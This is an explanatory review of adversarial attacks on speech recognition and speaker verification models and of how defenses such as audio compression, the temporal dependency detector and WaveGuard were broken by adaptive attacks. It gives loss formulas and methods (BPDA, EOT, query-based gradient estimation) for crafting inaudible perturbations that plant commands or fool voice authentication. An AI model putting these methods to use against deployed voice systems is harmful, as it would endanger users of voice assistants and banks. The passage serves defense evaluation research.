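# How Published Defenses for Speech and Audio Models Have Failed Under Adaptive Attack

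## How speech models are attacked and what an adaptive attack is

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) models turn speech into text, for example in voice assistants. Speaker recognition models identify who is talking or verify a claimed identity, and some financial services use them to authenticate customers. Attackers can fool both kinds of model with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make the model give a wrong output or one the attacker chose. The altered clip may sound to a listener like the original with a faint hiss, but the model may transcribe it as a different sentence or accept it as a different person.

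Researchers have published many defenses against such inputs, and other researchers have broken many of them, mostly with adaptive attacks. In an adaptive attack, the attacker uses knowledge of the defense to design an attack on the whole defended system. A non-adaptive attack, which is weaker, is built against the undefended model and then tried on the defended one.

### From waveform to text or identity

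A digital recording is a list of numbers called samples. In the 16-bit format, each sample lies between −32,768 and 32,767, and speech systems commonly use 16,000 samples per second. Most models first convert the samples into another form. Carlini and Wagner's *Audio Adversarial Examples* (2018) attacked Mozilla's version of DeepSpeech, which cuts the audio into 50 frames per second and computes a compact description of the frequencies in each frame. A neural network processes the frames in order. For each frame, it outputs a probability for each letter, for the space, and for a "blank" symbol that stands for no new character. A decoder then turns the probabilities into text, either by taking the most likely symbol in each frame (greedy decoding) or by comparing several candidate transcripts (beam search).

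Newer systems have the same basic structure with larger components. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares 86 systems as of March 2026 and groups the open ones by encoder, which turns audio into internal features, and decoder, which produces the text. Transformer decoders, including large language models, are the most accurate. Connectionist temporal classification (CTC) decoders, the type used in DeepSpeech, are less accurate but much faster, and they still make up a third of the decoders in that comparison. *Omnilingual ASR* (2025), which covers more than 1,600 languages, includes models built by adding one layer to a pretrained speech encoder and training with CTC.

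Speaker recognition starts from similar features but discards the words. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2022) describe the usual design in *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition*. A background model trained on thousands of speakers maps a clip to an embedding, a fixed-length vector that represents the voice. The system stores an embedding when a person enrolls, then scores how similar it is to the embedding of a new clip. A verification system accepts the speaker if the score reaches a threshold. A closed-set identification system always names the enrolled speaker with the highest score, while an open-set system rejects the clip if that score falls below the threshold.

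### The Carlini–Wagner attack

To train a network, engineers compute a loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is, and adjust the network's parameters to reduce it. They choose the adjustments using the gradient, which gives the change in the loss that a small change in each parameter would cause. An attacker can use the same procedure but hold the parameters fixed and adjust the audio instead. Carlini and Wagner did this to DeepSpeech, computing gradients back through the network and the frequency analysis to the individual audio samples.

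Their attack takes a clip *x* and a target phrase *t*, and looks for a perturbation *δ*, one number per sample, that solves

minimize ‖δ‖² + c · ℓ(x + δ, t), subject to dBₓ(δ) ≤ τ

The first term keeps the perturbation small overall. The second is the loss towards the target phrase, weighted by the constant *c*. The bound *τ* caps the loudest point of the perturbation relative to the loudest point of the speech.

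For ℓ, the attack uses the CTC loss, which DeepSpeech is also trained to minimize. A transcript lists the characters in order but doesn't give the frame in which each one occurs, and a speaker may stretch a vowel over many frames. CTC therefore computes the probability of a phrase by summing the probabilities of all frame-by-frame sequences that reduce to it when one merges repeated symbols and then deletes blanks. For example, the sequence "a a b blank blank b" reduces to "abb". The CTC loss is the negative logarithm of the phrase's probability.

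If a clip has two frames and the target is "a", the network might give "a" a probability of 0.6 in the first frame and 0.5 in the second, with the rest on the blank. Three sequences reduce to "a": "a a" (0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30), "a blank" (0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30) and "blank a" (0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20). Their probabilities sum to 0.80, so the loss is −ln 0.80, or about 0.22. If the network had put nearly all its probability on other letters, the loss would be large, and the attacker would keep changing samples until the loss fell. This takes many steps. Carlini and Wagner found that a single step along the gradient lowers the loss at first and then stalls well short of the target phrase.

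Each time the model outputs the target phrase exactly, the attacker saves the perturbation, tightens the bound *τ* and searches again, stopping when the search finds no further solution. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the standard code cuts the bound by 10 percent after each success, while *WaveGuard* (Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues, 2021) multiplies it by 0.8. From a starting bound of 500 sample units, reaching about 84 takes eight successes at *WaveGuard*'s rate and seventeen at the standard rate. The result is only the quietest perturbation that this particular search found. A badly tuned search will return a louder one, which makes the defense look harder to beat than it is.

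Carlini and Wagner took 100 clips from the Common Voice dataset and chose ten wrong target phrases for each, and every attack succeeded. The mean distortion was −31 dB, roughly the difference between the background noise of a quiet room and a person talking. A refined loss that stops optimizing characters that already match the target lowered the mean to −38 dB, but those examples worked reliably only against greedy decoding. The attack also made classical music transcribe as speech, at −20 dB. Making speech transcribe as silence was easier, with distortion below −45 dB.

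The 2018 attack needed full access to the model, and its examples stopped working when played through a loudspeaker and recorded again. Later work has made progress on the second limit. *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (2026) tests its attacks by playing them on a portable speaker and recording them with a laptop's microphone. In *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)*, Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026) still use the 2018 attack's objective against CTC and Transformer models and against Whisper, OpenAI's widely used ASR system. They also use a psychoacoustic variant, which penalizes noise that the speech would not mask for a human ear. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) describes Whisper as still highly vulnerable to adversarial examples.

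### What the attacker knows and what the defender wants

A threat model specifies what the attacker knows, can do and is trying to achieve. Chen, Zhao and colleagues separate knowledge of the model from knowledge of the defense. A white-box attacker sees the model's parameters and gradients, while a black-box attacker can only send inputs and read outputs. Either may or may not know about the defense, which gives four combinations. The white-box adaptive attacker, who knows both the model and the defense, is the most demanding opponent, and a defense claimed to be secure in the white-box setting must be tested against that attacker.

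Black-box attackers also differ in how much of a model's output they can see. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, attacked an image classifier under three levels of access. With all the class probabilities visible, the attack needed a median of 11,550 queries. The median rose to 49,624 when the attacker saw only the top class and its probability, and to 2.7 million when the attacker saw only the top label. The attacks succeeded in at least 90 percent of cases at all three levels, so hiding the scores increased the number of queries needed but did not prevent the attack.

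Attacks also differ in their goals. A targeted attack must produce one chosen output, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong one. Targeted attacks matter more against ASR, since an attacker gains little from turning "sentence" into "sentense". In speaker recognition, an untargeted attack can be serious because an intruder may not care which enrolled speaker they are mistaken for.

Defenders usually take one of three approaches. Prevention aims to make the model give the right output on adversarial examples, typically through adversarial training, which generates attacks during training and teaches the model to resist them. Detection leaves the model unchanged and flags suspicious clips for rejection. Purification tries to remove the perturbation before the model uses the audio, for instance by compressing the audio or rebuilding it with a generative model.

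An adaptive attacker's task depends on whether the defense purifies audio or detects attacks. Against a purifier, the perturbation has to survive the cleaning, so the attacker includes the purifier in the loss and optimizes the transcript of the cleaned clip. Against a detector, the attacker adds a term to the loss so that the clip both produces the target phrase and passes as clean. The same audio filter can be used in either kind of defense. Hussain and colleagues, for example, detect attacks by comparing transcripts before and after filtering, which does not require the filter to restore the original words.

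### Gradient masking and the ways around it

These attacks rely on useful gradients, and a defense can spoil the gradients without removing the adversarial examples, which is called gradient masking. The attack then fails and the defense looks strong, but a better search method can still find the adversarial examples. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine image defenses from a single conference and found that seven relied on this effect. They broke six of the seven completely and one partially.

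Suppose, for example, that a defense rounds every sample to the nearest multiple of 256. Samples of 1,000 and 1,001 both become 1,024. A change that small doesn't affect the output, so the gradient is zero and gives the attacker no information. Larger changes can still affect the output, since a sample of 1,153 becomes 1,280. The attacker only needs to know in which direction to change the samples.

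Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) supplies that direction. The attacker runs the real defense, including the rounding, on the forward pass and substitutes an approximate gradient on the backward pass. If the defense's output stays close to its input, the simplest substitute treats the defense as if it changed nothing. In the rounding example, the attacker computes the model's gradient at 1,024, finds that a higher value would help, and raises the original sample a little. After enough steps, the sample passes 1,152 and the rounded value jumps. Individual steps may be wrong, but over many iterations they add up to a working attack. Carlini and Wagner, following that work, used this simple form to make their audio examples survive MP3 compression.

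Defenses that use randomness cause a different problem. If a defense picks a filter at random for each clip, a gradient computed under one filter may point the wrong way under the next. Expectation over Transformation (EOT), which *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) introduced for images, averages the gradients over many random choices at each step. Suppose the gradient of the target's score with respect to one audio sample is +3 under filter A and −1 under filter B, and the defense uses each filter half the time. An attacker who uses a single draw per step moves the sample the wrong way on half the steps. The average gradient is +1, so the attacker should raise the sample's value. The attacker needs to know how the defense makes its random draws, but doesn't need to predict the next one.

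A black-box attacker has no gradient to begin with and has to estimate one from outputs. Natural evolution strategies (NES) do this with random noise. In *Who is Real Bob?* (2019), by Chen, Chen and colleagues, an attack called FAKEBOB makes 50 noisy copies of a clip at each step, in 25 pairs: one copy adds a noise pattern and its partner subtracts the same pattern. Suppose the loss is 0.40 with a pattern added and 0.44 with it subtracted. Adding the pattern evidently helps, so it gets weight in that direction. In symbols, for *m* copies with noise patterns *uⱼ* and noise size *σ*,

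gradient ≈ (1 / mσ) · Σⱼ f(x + σuⱼ) · uⱼ

FAKEBOB must also estimate the system's hidden acceptance threshold. It raises its estimate in small steps, pushing the clip's score up to each new estimate until the system accepts the clip. On one system, its final estimate was 1.47, and the true threshold was 1.45. The full attack fooled open-source speaker recognition systems 99 percent of the time. Against one of them it needed 86 steps on average, or about 4,300 queries at 50 per step. Because NES uses only the system's outputs, it can sometimes get past a defense that defeats ordinary gradient attacks. Athalye and colleagues therefore treat a black-box attack that beats a white-box one as a symptom of gradient masking.

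### How researchers measure success

Word error rate (WER) is the edit distance in words between a model's transcript and a reference transcript, divided by the number of words in the reference. If the reference is "open the front door" and the model returns "open a front door now", there is one substitution and one insertion, so the WER is two errors over four words, or 50 percent. Character error rate (CER) does the same with characters. Srivastav and colleagues remove punctuation and capitalization before counting errors, while Hussain and colleagues divide by the length of the longer transcript, which keeps the rate from exceeding 100 percent. Sentence error rate is stricter and counts any transcript with a mistake as wrong. The success rate of a targeted attack is usually stricter still, because the output must match the attacker's phrase exactly.

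A speaker verification system can accept an impostor (a false acceptance) or reject the rightful speaker (a false rejection). Raising the threshold reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections. The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where the two are equally frequent. One system in the FAKEBOB experiments had 11 percent false acceptances and 1 percent false rejections at its chosen threshold, so its EER was between 1 and 11 percent.

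Detectors are usually scored by the area under the detection curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen adversarial clip gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 1.0 means perfect separation, 0.5 is chance, and below 0.5 the detector tends to rate clean clips as more suspicious than adversarial ones. AUC averages over all thresholds, including ones nobody would deploy. At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, a voice assistant wrongly rejects 100 of every 10,000 genuine commands, so performance at very low false-alarm rates can matter more than the average.

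Distortion is the size of the perturbation, and it comes in several units. The simplest is the maximum change to any sample. Carlini and Wagner express this in decibels relative to the peak of the speech:

dBₓ(δ) = 20 · log₁₀(largest change / largest sample in the clip)

A maximum change of 41 on a clip with a peak amplitude of 10,000 is 20 · log₁₀(41/10,000), or about −47.7 dB, and a change of 46 is about −46.7 dB. Tramèr and colleagues needed a median distortion of 41 without a particular ASR detector in place and 46 with it. The detector therefore increased the amplitude of the attacker's noise by 12 percent, which made it only 1 dB louder.

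The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) compares the average power of the speech and the perturbation instead of their peaks, and higher values mean quieter noise. FAKEBOB's average of 31.5 dB on one system means that the perturbation had about 0.07 percent of the power of the speech. SNR and maximum change can disagree, because a single click and a steady hiss may have the same maximum change even though the hiss has far more power and a much worse SNR. Segmental SNR calculates the ratio for each frame and averages the results, which follows human hearing more closely. PESQ, a standard speech-quality score from −0.5 to 4.5, uses a model of the auditory system.

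### Why attacks that ignore the defense show little

The Carlini–Wagner search stops at the quietest perturbation that still produces the attacker's phrase, so its examples are fragile. Its designers reported that random noise too faint to change the transcripts of normal clips removed the attacker's phrase. Nearly any processing of the audio will therefore "defeat" such examples, which means a non-adaptive test of a filter mostly measures how fragile the old examples were.

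An attacker who knows about the processing can plan for it. Carlini and Wagner used EOT to produce examples that survived added noise, but these needed about 10 dB more distortion, or roughly three times the amplitude. Surviving MP3 compression required about 15 dB more. A defender ought to report how much louder or slower an attack has to become to beat the defense. A high score against attacks that ignore the defense doesn't measure this, and Tramèr and colleagues would move such results to an appendix, as a sanity check.

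Passing an adaptive test is limited evidence that a defense works, because the test is only as good as the attack the defense's designers devised. Tramèr and colleagues circumvented thirteen published defenses, almost all of which had already passed an adaptive test. Athalye and colleagues point to an underlying asymmetry, since a defender has to show that no attack can succeed, while an attacker needs only one that does.

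## Temporal dependency detection, published in 2019 and broken in 2020

Some of the earliest defenses for speech recognition compressed the audio. *ADAGIO* (Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues, 2018) presented an interactive tool for testing this approach. A user uploads a recording, chooses a phrase that DeepSpeech should output instead, runs 100 steps of the Carlini–Wagner attack, and compresses the result to see whether the original words come back. The tool offers MP3 and Adaptive Multi-Rate (AMR), a format designed for speech. Both formats discard sounds that people are unlikely to hear, and Das and colleagues expected compression to remove the attacker's faint noise too.

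The test covered 100 Common Voice clips with five target phrases each. DeepSpeech transcribed 92.45 percent of the 500 adversarial examples as the exact target phrase, but none of them after AMR or MP3 compression. However, compression did not reliably recover what the speaker had said. Compressed adversarial clips had a word error rate (WER) of 67 percent with AMR and 78 percent with MP3, compared with 37 percent for clean, uncompressed clips. AMR also raised the WER on clean clips to 49 percent.

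Das and colleagues assumed an attacker who doesn't know about the compression, arguing that an adaptive attack is too slow and often fails to converge. These obstacles offer little protection. An attacker who needs only one working clip can wait for a slow search, and a search that doesn't converge may only need better tuning. Carlini and Wagner, whose attack the tool uses, had already made adversarial examples that survive MP3 compression.

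### Attacks on simple transformations

Yang, Li and colleagues were more careful in *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency* (2018), which they presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2019. Before proposing their own defense, they tested four simple ways of processing the audio. Quantization rounds the audio with a step size *q*, as in the earlier BPDA example. Local smoothing replaces each sample with the median or average of its neighbors. Down-sampling halves the sampling rate to 8,000 samples per second and then reconstructs the signal. An autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress its input and rebuild it, is the fourth method.

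Three of the four transformations looked useful against attacks that weren't designed to get around them. On adversarial clips made from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings, quantization with a step of 256 cut the WER from 103 to 29 percent, while raising the WER on clean clips only from 3.05 to 3.5 percent. It worked less well on Common Voice, where it cut the WER on adversarial clips from 96 to 71 percent and raised the WER on clean clips from 27.5 to 43 percent. The autoencoder hardly helped, leaving the WER on adversarial LibriSpeech clips at 99 percent and raising it to 30 percent on clean ones.

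Some of these tests were very easy to pass. Quantization lowered the success rate of an attack on a classifier of one-word commands from 84 to 2.1 percent. But that attack never changed a sample by more than 5 units, so rounding to multiples of 256 removed nearly all of its changes.

Yang and colleagues then assumed that the attacker knows the transformation. For quantization, they replaced the perturbation *δ* in the Carlini–Wagner objective with *qδ*:

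minimize ‖qδ‖² + c · ℓ(x + qδ, t)

The variable *δ* now counts quantization steps instead of sample units, and rounding preserves any whole number of steps. With *q* = 256, a sample of 1,000 rounds to 1,024. Adding one step gives 1,256, which rounds to 1,280, still 256 higher. Down-sampling was easier to handle, because the attacker can optimize the samples it keeps. For median smoothing, the attacker passes the gradient back to whichever sample was the median.

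All three defenses failed against adaptive attacks. On 50 LibriSpeech clips, the attacks succeeded 92 percent of the time against down-sampling and 98 percent against both quantization and median smoothing. On 50 Common Voice clips, the rates were 90 percent against down-sampling, 100 percent against quantization, and 96 percent against median smoothing.

These attacks were louder than the originals. Down-sampling and median smoothing added 12 to 15 dB of distortion, about as much as Carlini and Wagner had needed to survive MP3 compression. Quantization added about 25 dB, raising the distortion from −36 to −11 dB on LibriSpeech and to −9.5 dB on Common Voice, which makes the noise some 18 to 20 times larger in amplitude. Yang and colleagues described this increase as too small for listeners to mind, which is hard to accept because the range they called tolerable ended at −15 dB. But their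 objective probably overstates how much distortion an attacker needs to overcome quantization. It moves any sample it changes by at least 256 units, even when a much smaller change would cross a rounding boundary. A BPDA attack doesn't have that restriction.

### Comparing part of a transcript with the whole

Yang and colleagues instead proposed a detector that relies on temporal dependency, meaning that each moment of speech is related to what comes before and after it. The detector transcribes the whole clip, then transcribes the first fraction *k* of it alone. It measures the edit distance between this partial transcript and the same length of text from the start of the full transcript. If the distance is large, it flags the clip as adversarial.

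In one test, the speech recognizer transcribed a clean clip as "then good bye said the rats and they went home". It transcribed the first half alone as "then good bye said the raps", with one wrong word out of six. It transcribed an adversarial version of the clip as "this is an adversarial example", but the first half of that version as "thes on adequate", in which no word matches the start of the full transcript.

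Liu and Ditzler, in *Adversarial Audio Attacks that Evade Temporal Dependency*, later offered an explanation based on DeepSpeech's design. The network reads each clip forwards and backwards, so its output for an early frame depends partly on later sound. Cutting off the end changes what the backward pass carries to earlier frames. The transcription of natural speech mostly survives this because the early sounds correspond to the early words. In an adversarial clip, the early sounds don't correspond to the attacker's chosen words, and the perturbation was tuned on the intact clip.

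With *k* = 1/2 and WER as the distance, the detector reached an AUC of 0.936 on Common Voice and 0.930 on LibriSpeech. CER gave similar figures, and the best LibriSpeech result, 0.969, used CER with *k* = 4/5. A small neural network trained directly to separate clean from adversarial clips reached only 0.712 and 0.645. The detector also caught every example Yang and colleagues tried from CommanderSong, an attack that hides voice commands in popular songs. The detector needs no retraining and works with any ASR model, but it requires a second transcription. Yang and colleagues did not apply it to one-second voice commands, which are too short to show much temporal dependency.

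### The designers' own adaptive attacks

Yang and colleagues argued that the detector is hard to attack even for someone who knows *k*, because the checking process is not differentiable. The edit distance is not differentiable, but an attacker doesn't need its gradient. Both transcripts come from the same differentiable network, so the attacker can choose a target phrase for each and minimize two ordinary CTC losses. Of the three attacks Yang and colleagues tried, only the last used this approach.

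The segment attack perturbed only the first part of the clip, to try to make that part transcribe the same way alone as in the full clip. It succeeded on 2 percent of the clips. In one example, the full transcript began "this is an adversarial" and ended in fragments of the original sentence, but the first half alone gave "this is a agamsa".

In the concatenation attack, Yang and colleagues attacked two parts of the audio separately and then joined them. One version tried to put the beginning of the target phrase in the first part and the rest in the second. The other tried to put the whole phrase in the first part and silence in the second. Both versions failed. For example, two halves that were separately transcribed as "this is an" and "adversarial example" became "this is a quantity of people and set to work in a lift" when joined. Yang and colleagues took this as a sign of how much temporal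 dependency matters in audio. A simpler explanation is that the attack never optimized the joined clip, which is the one the detector examines.

The combination attack did optimize both inputs at once:

minimize ‖δ‖² + c · (ℓ(x + δ, t) + ℓ((x + δ)ₖ, tₖ))

The first loss pushes the full clip towards the target phrase *t*. The second pushes the first part of the clip, (x + δ)ₖ, towards the first part of the phrase, tₖ. The attacker chooses one or more splits to optimize for, and the detector uses a fixed split or draws one at random between 0.2 and 0.8. The table gives the detector's AUC with WER as the distance. A lower AUC is better for the attacker.

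| Splits the attack optimized | Detector at 1/2 | Detector at 2/3 | Detector at 3/4 | Detector at a random split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.607 | 0.957 | 0.943 | 0.889 |
| 1/2, 2/3 | 0.633 | 0.536 | 0.942 | 0.801 |
| 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 | 0.665 | 0.653 | 0.633 | 0.785 |
| 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 | 0.701 | 0.684 | 0.681 | 0.742 |
| 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5, 5/6 | 0.736 | 0.723 | 0.715 | 0.734 |
| Random, 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.880 | 0.922 | 0.952 | 0.873 |

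When attacker and detector both used the midpoint, the AUC fell from 0.930 to 0.607, and with CER as the distance it was 0.518, barely better than chance. The detector with a fixed split at 1/2, which had produced the main results, had therefore failed its designers' own test, and the claim of robustness now depended on random splits. Yang and colleagues wrote that the randomized detector "appears to be robust in all cases". In their summary of the adaptive tests, they reported only one pair of scores for the combination attack, 0.873 and 0.877, from the setting where both sides choose the split at random.

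The last column of the table doesn't support that confidence. Yang and colleagues observed that the attack weakens as it targets more splits, which is true against a detector with a fixed split at 1/2. Against the randomized detector, however, each added split helped the attacker, lowering the AUC from 0.889 to 0.734. The attack was also optimized only for splits at 1/2 or later, while half of the detector's random draws fall below 1/2.

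The bottom row is also suspicious. An attack that trains on the detector's own distribution of splits should do at least as well as one that trains on five fixed splits, but it did much worse (0.873 against 0.734), most likely because its search was poor.

Co-author Pin-Yu Chen of IBM told TechTalks, in *Protecting AI models against audio adversarial attacks* (2019), that the team had tried to break its own defense using attacks designed with knowledge of it, and that the best ones they could think of had failed. Chen added that a method designed to withstand white-box attacks would also withstand weaker black-box ones.

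### How Tramèr and colleagues broke the detector

Tramèr and colleagues chose this defense because it was the only one they had seen at the three main machine learning conferences that wasn't about image classification. They considered the combination attack almost exactly the right one, but they doubted the result because the attack didn't always succeed, even with no limit on distortion.

An attack with no distortion limit should always succeed eventually, because the attacker can turn the original clip into a recording of someone actually saying the target phrase. That recording will transcribe as the target phrase, and the transcript of its first half will match the start of the full transcript about as well as it does for natural speech. A perturbation that works therefore exists for practically every clip, and an attack that fails to find one is searching badly. The segment attack's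 2 percent success rate and the AUC of 0.873 measured how well the attacks were built, so they couldn't show that the detector was strong.

Tramèr and colleagues guessed that the fault lay in how the combination attack weighted its two losses, since it used one constant for both, though they expected a separate weight for each. They also guessed that the attack's code may have contained a mistake, because the standard attack code is complicated and mistakes in it are hard to find. They could not check either guess because they had the detector's source code but not the attack's.

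They rebuilt the attack, starting with the single weight, and found that it was enough. Their loss for one split was

ℓ(x + δ, t) + ℓ((x + δ)ₖ, t₁…ₗ)

where *l* is the number of characters that the model currently transcribes from the first part of the clip, and t₁…ₗ is the first *l* characters of the target phrase. This matches the comparison that the detector makes, since the detector also takes its length from the shorter transcript.

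The second loss always uses the target phrase rather than the model's current output. Suppose the target is "this is an adversarial example", the full clip currently transcribes as "the man every", and the first half's transcript is ten characters long. The attack pushes the first half towards "this is an". If the attacker instead tried to make the two current transcripts agree, the second loss would push the first half towards "the man ev" while the other loss pushed the full clip away from that text, so the two losses would conflict.

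To beat the randomized detector, Tramèr and colleagues required the attack to succeed at splits of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 at once. They hoped that such examples would also pass at the splits in between, and in their tests they did. The attack tightened its distortion bound only when the full transcript matched the target exactly and the partial transcripts matched it too. Yang and colleagues had also tried three splits at once, but their detector still scored 0.785 when it drew its split at random. The results differed because of where each attack placed its splits and how well it searched.

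The new attack produced the target phrase and fooled the detector on every clip. An attack with no limit on distortion is guaranteed to succeed, so the useful measure is how much distortion it needed. The median was 46 sample units, compared with 41 without the detector, which is the 1 dB increase mentioned earlier. Tramèr and colleagues judged the defense to be not much better than simple ones such as quantization. They also concluded from the random splits that randomness rarely helps a defense that has no principled reason for using it.

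### Other ways past the detector

The attack in *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"* (Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues, 2019) had already got past the detector, though it wasn't designed to. Its purpose was to help dissidents whose phone calls a government transcribes automatically. The attack splits a recording into components such as its individual frequencies, deletes the faintest ones and rebuilds the audio. It uses a binary search over the deletion threshold to look for the smallest change that still causes a wrong transcript. This takes at most 15 queries and requires no knowledge of the model. The attack is untargeted, so it can't insert a command.

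Abdullah and colleagues tested the detector, splitting each clip at the midpoint, on 266 adversarial and 534 clean clips transcribed by Google's speech service. They assumed that the attacker knew nothing about the detector. The detector's AUC was 0.527, close to guessing. This score excludes about a fifth of the adversarial clips, which produced no transcript whether whole or split. Including them would have lowered the score, because two empty transcripts match perfectly and the detector would have passed those clips as clean.

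The model and recordings differed from those in the 2019 tests, so the two AUCs are not directly comparable. Still, the result suggests that the detector responds to something specific to targeted attacks. A targeted perturbation has to make the model transcribe an unrelated sentence across the whole clip, and cutting the clip disrupts this. Deleting faint frequencies damages every part of the recording similarly, so the model probably makes the same mistakes on the first half whether or not the second half follows.

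*Generating Robust Audio Adversarial Examples with Temporal Dependency* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, IJCAI 2020) presented a targeted attack called Iterative Proportional Clipping, which limits the change to each sample to a fixed fraction of that sample's value. With the fraction they used, 0.2, a sample of 5,000 can change by up to 1,000, but a sample of 10 by only 2. At each step, the attack computes the gradient of the CTC loss and clips the perturbation to these limits, so silences stay almost silent and the waveform keeps its overall shape. In a study with 20 listeners and two clips, 70 and 65 percent heard nothing abnormal, compared with 60 and 45 percent for Carlini–Wagner examples, and nobody heard the target phrase.

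With the split at the midpoint, the detector's AUC against this attack was 0.524 using WER and 0.507 using CER. It did better at some other splits, reaching 0.770 with WER at *k* = 2/3. Zhang and colleagues compared these scores with much higher ones for the Carlini–Wagner attack, such as 0.930 at the midpoint. Those higher scores are identical to the ones Yang and colleagues had reported for DeepSpeech, but Zhang and colleagues attacked a different model, Wav2letter+. Wav2letter+ is a convolutional network that computes its output from windows of nearby sound, whereas DeepSpeech also processes the whole clip backward. Cutting a clip may therefore disturb Wav2letter+'s output less than DeepSpeech's, whatever the attack, so some of the drop in AUC may come from the change of model.

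The two groups also meant different things by temporal dependency. Zhang and colleagues measured how closely the altered waveform follows the original, whereas the detector measures whether two transcripts agree. The attack's loss contains no term for the partial transcript, so the attack doesn't directly target the detector. This may be why its results vary so much from one split to another.

In December 2020, Liu and Ditzler published an attack that targeted the cause they had identified inside DeepSpeech. They added a term to the Carlini–Wagner loss that penalizes the influence of the network's memory of other frames and rewards the influence of the current frame. If each character depends mainly on the sound at that moment, cutting the clip should change the transcript little. The attack lowered the detector's AUC to 0.66 with WER and 0.62 with CER.

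The examples averaged 2.5 wrong characters in a 27-character target phrase, compared with 1.1 for the ordinary attack. Liu and Ditzler reported distortion of −30 dB, which is 15 dB more than the −45 dB they gave for the ordinary attack. However, Carlini and Wagner reported a mean of −31 dB for the ordinary attack, which would make the difference only about 1 dB. The simpler method of optimizing the partial transcripts directly worked better, since it fooled the detector every time and produced the target phrase exactly.

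Researchers have kept using the detector to test new methods. *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2024) describes an attack that builds its examples on several substitute models, without querying the target. All of its examples evaded the detector at splits of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. *Whispering Under the Eaves* (2025) covers perturbations meant to keep speech private from ASR systems, and it lists the detector among the countermeasures they should withstand. Researchers still used the detector as a baseline for new defenses in 2026.

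## WaveGuard: detecting attacks by transforming the audio and comparing transcripts

The temporal dependency detector cuts a clip short and checks whether the transcript changes. WaveGuard, which Hussain and colleagues presented in 2021, keeps the whole clip but processes it. It transcribes the original audio *x*, applies a transformation *g*, transcribes the result, and flags the clip if the two transcripts differ too much:

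CER(C(x), C(g(x))) > θ

Here C is the ASR model and θ is a threshold. Mild processing should leave the transcript of natural speech intact but disrupt a fragile adversarial example. In one test, the model transcribed an attacked clip as "browse to evil dot com". After one of the transformations, it transcribed the clip as "i'm sure i don't know what you'e talking about", which matches what the speaker had said except for one missing letter.

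Hussain and colleagues knew that Tramèr and colleagues had broken the earlier detector, and they tested their own with a white-box adaptive attack. The attack defeated three of their five transformations. They concluded that the other two, which rebuild the audio from a compact description based on human hearing or the human voice, were robust unless the attacker used clearly audible noise. That conclusion depends on how good their attack was.

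### The five transformations

Three of the transformations are simple. Quantization rounds each sample to 6 bits, which leaves 64 possible values about 1,024 units apart. Down-sampling reduces the rate from 16,000 to 6,000 samples per second, then fills in the missing samples by interpolation. Filtering finds the clip's typical frequency, then turns down everything above 1.5 times that frequency and everything below a tenth of it.

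Mel extraction-inversion converts the audio to a Mel spectrogram and back. The extraction step cuts the clip into short overlapping frames and computes the strength (magnitude) and timing (phase) of each frequency. It discards the phase, merges the magnitudes into 80 bands that are narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones, as in human hearing, and takes logarithms. Many waveforms share the same Mel spectrogram, so the inversion step can only estimate the original. It first estimates the full set of magnitudes from the 80 bands, then the phases, for instance with the Griffin-Lim algorithm. Griffin-Lim starts from arbitrary phases, builds a waveform, and computes that waveform's magnitudes and phases. It then keeps the new phases, restores the magnitudes it started with, and repeats.

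Linear predictive coding (LPC) treats speech as a simple sound source, the vocal cords, passing through a filter, the vocal tract. It predicts each sample from the previous *p* samples:

x(n) = a₁x(n−1) + a₂x(n−2) + … + aₚx(n−p) + e(n)

The coefficients *a* describe the filter, and *e(n)* is the remainder, the part of the sample that the prediction misses. With *p* = 1 and a₁ = 0.9, for example, the prediction after a sample of 1,000 is 900, and if the actual value is 920, the remainder is 20. WaveGuard uses *p* = 20 and finds the coefficients that minimize the squared remainder in each 25-millisecond window (400 samples). It then discards the remainder and runs random noise through the filter instead. The result sounds something like a whisper and preserves the phonetic content but not the original waveform.

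Hussain and colleagues argued that an attacker would have to put the perturbation into the Mel bands or the LPC coefficients, and so change the speech sounds themselves. They acknowledged that ASR models often compute Mel features anyway, which complicates the argument for the Mel version. DeepSpeech does, so even without the defense, its neural network never receives most of what the extraction step discards. The new distortion comes from converting the features back to audio, because the algorithm estimates magnitudes and phases imperfectly.

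### Results against attacks that ignore the detector

Hussain and colleagues tested WaveGuard on 100 Common Voice clips with four existing attacks. They attacked DeepSpeech with the Carlini–Wagner attack and an untargeted "universal" attack, which adds the same noise to every clip. They attacked Google's Lingvo system with two targeted attacks, one that hides noise beneath the speech and one built to survive playback in a room.

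With a suitable strength for each transformation, all five detected the Carlini–Wagner and hidden-noise attacks with an AUC of at least 0.99. Only quantization fell below that against the room-proof attack, at 0.93. The universal attack was harder to detect, with AUCs from 0.91 to 0.97, because it garbles the original words rather than replacing them with an unrelated sentence, so the two transcripts differ less. The detector also adds fairly little time. On a processor that took 2.5 seconds to transcribe a clip, the Mel transformation took another 0.57 seconds, and the second transcription can run in parallel with the first.

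An attacker has to tailor the noise to the transformation, because just making it louder did not help. Hussain and colleagues scaled up perturbations made for undefended DeepSpeech to 8,000 sample units, and the Mel and LPC detectors still scored 0.99.

### The adaptive attack

The attacker needs both transcripts to match the target phrase *t*, so the loss has a part for each:

minimize c · ‖δ‖² + c₁ · ℓ(x + δ, t) + c₂ · ℓ(g(x + δ), t), subject to |δ| ≤ ε for every sample

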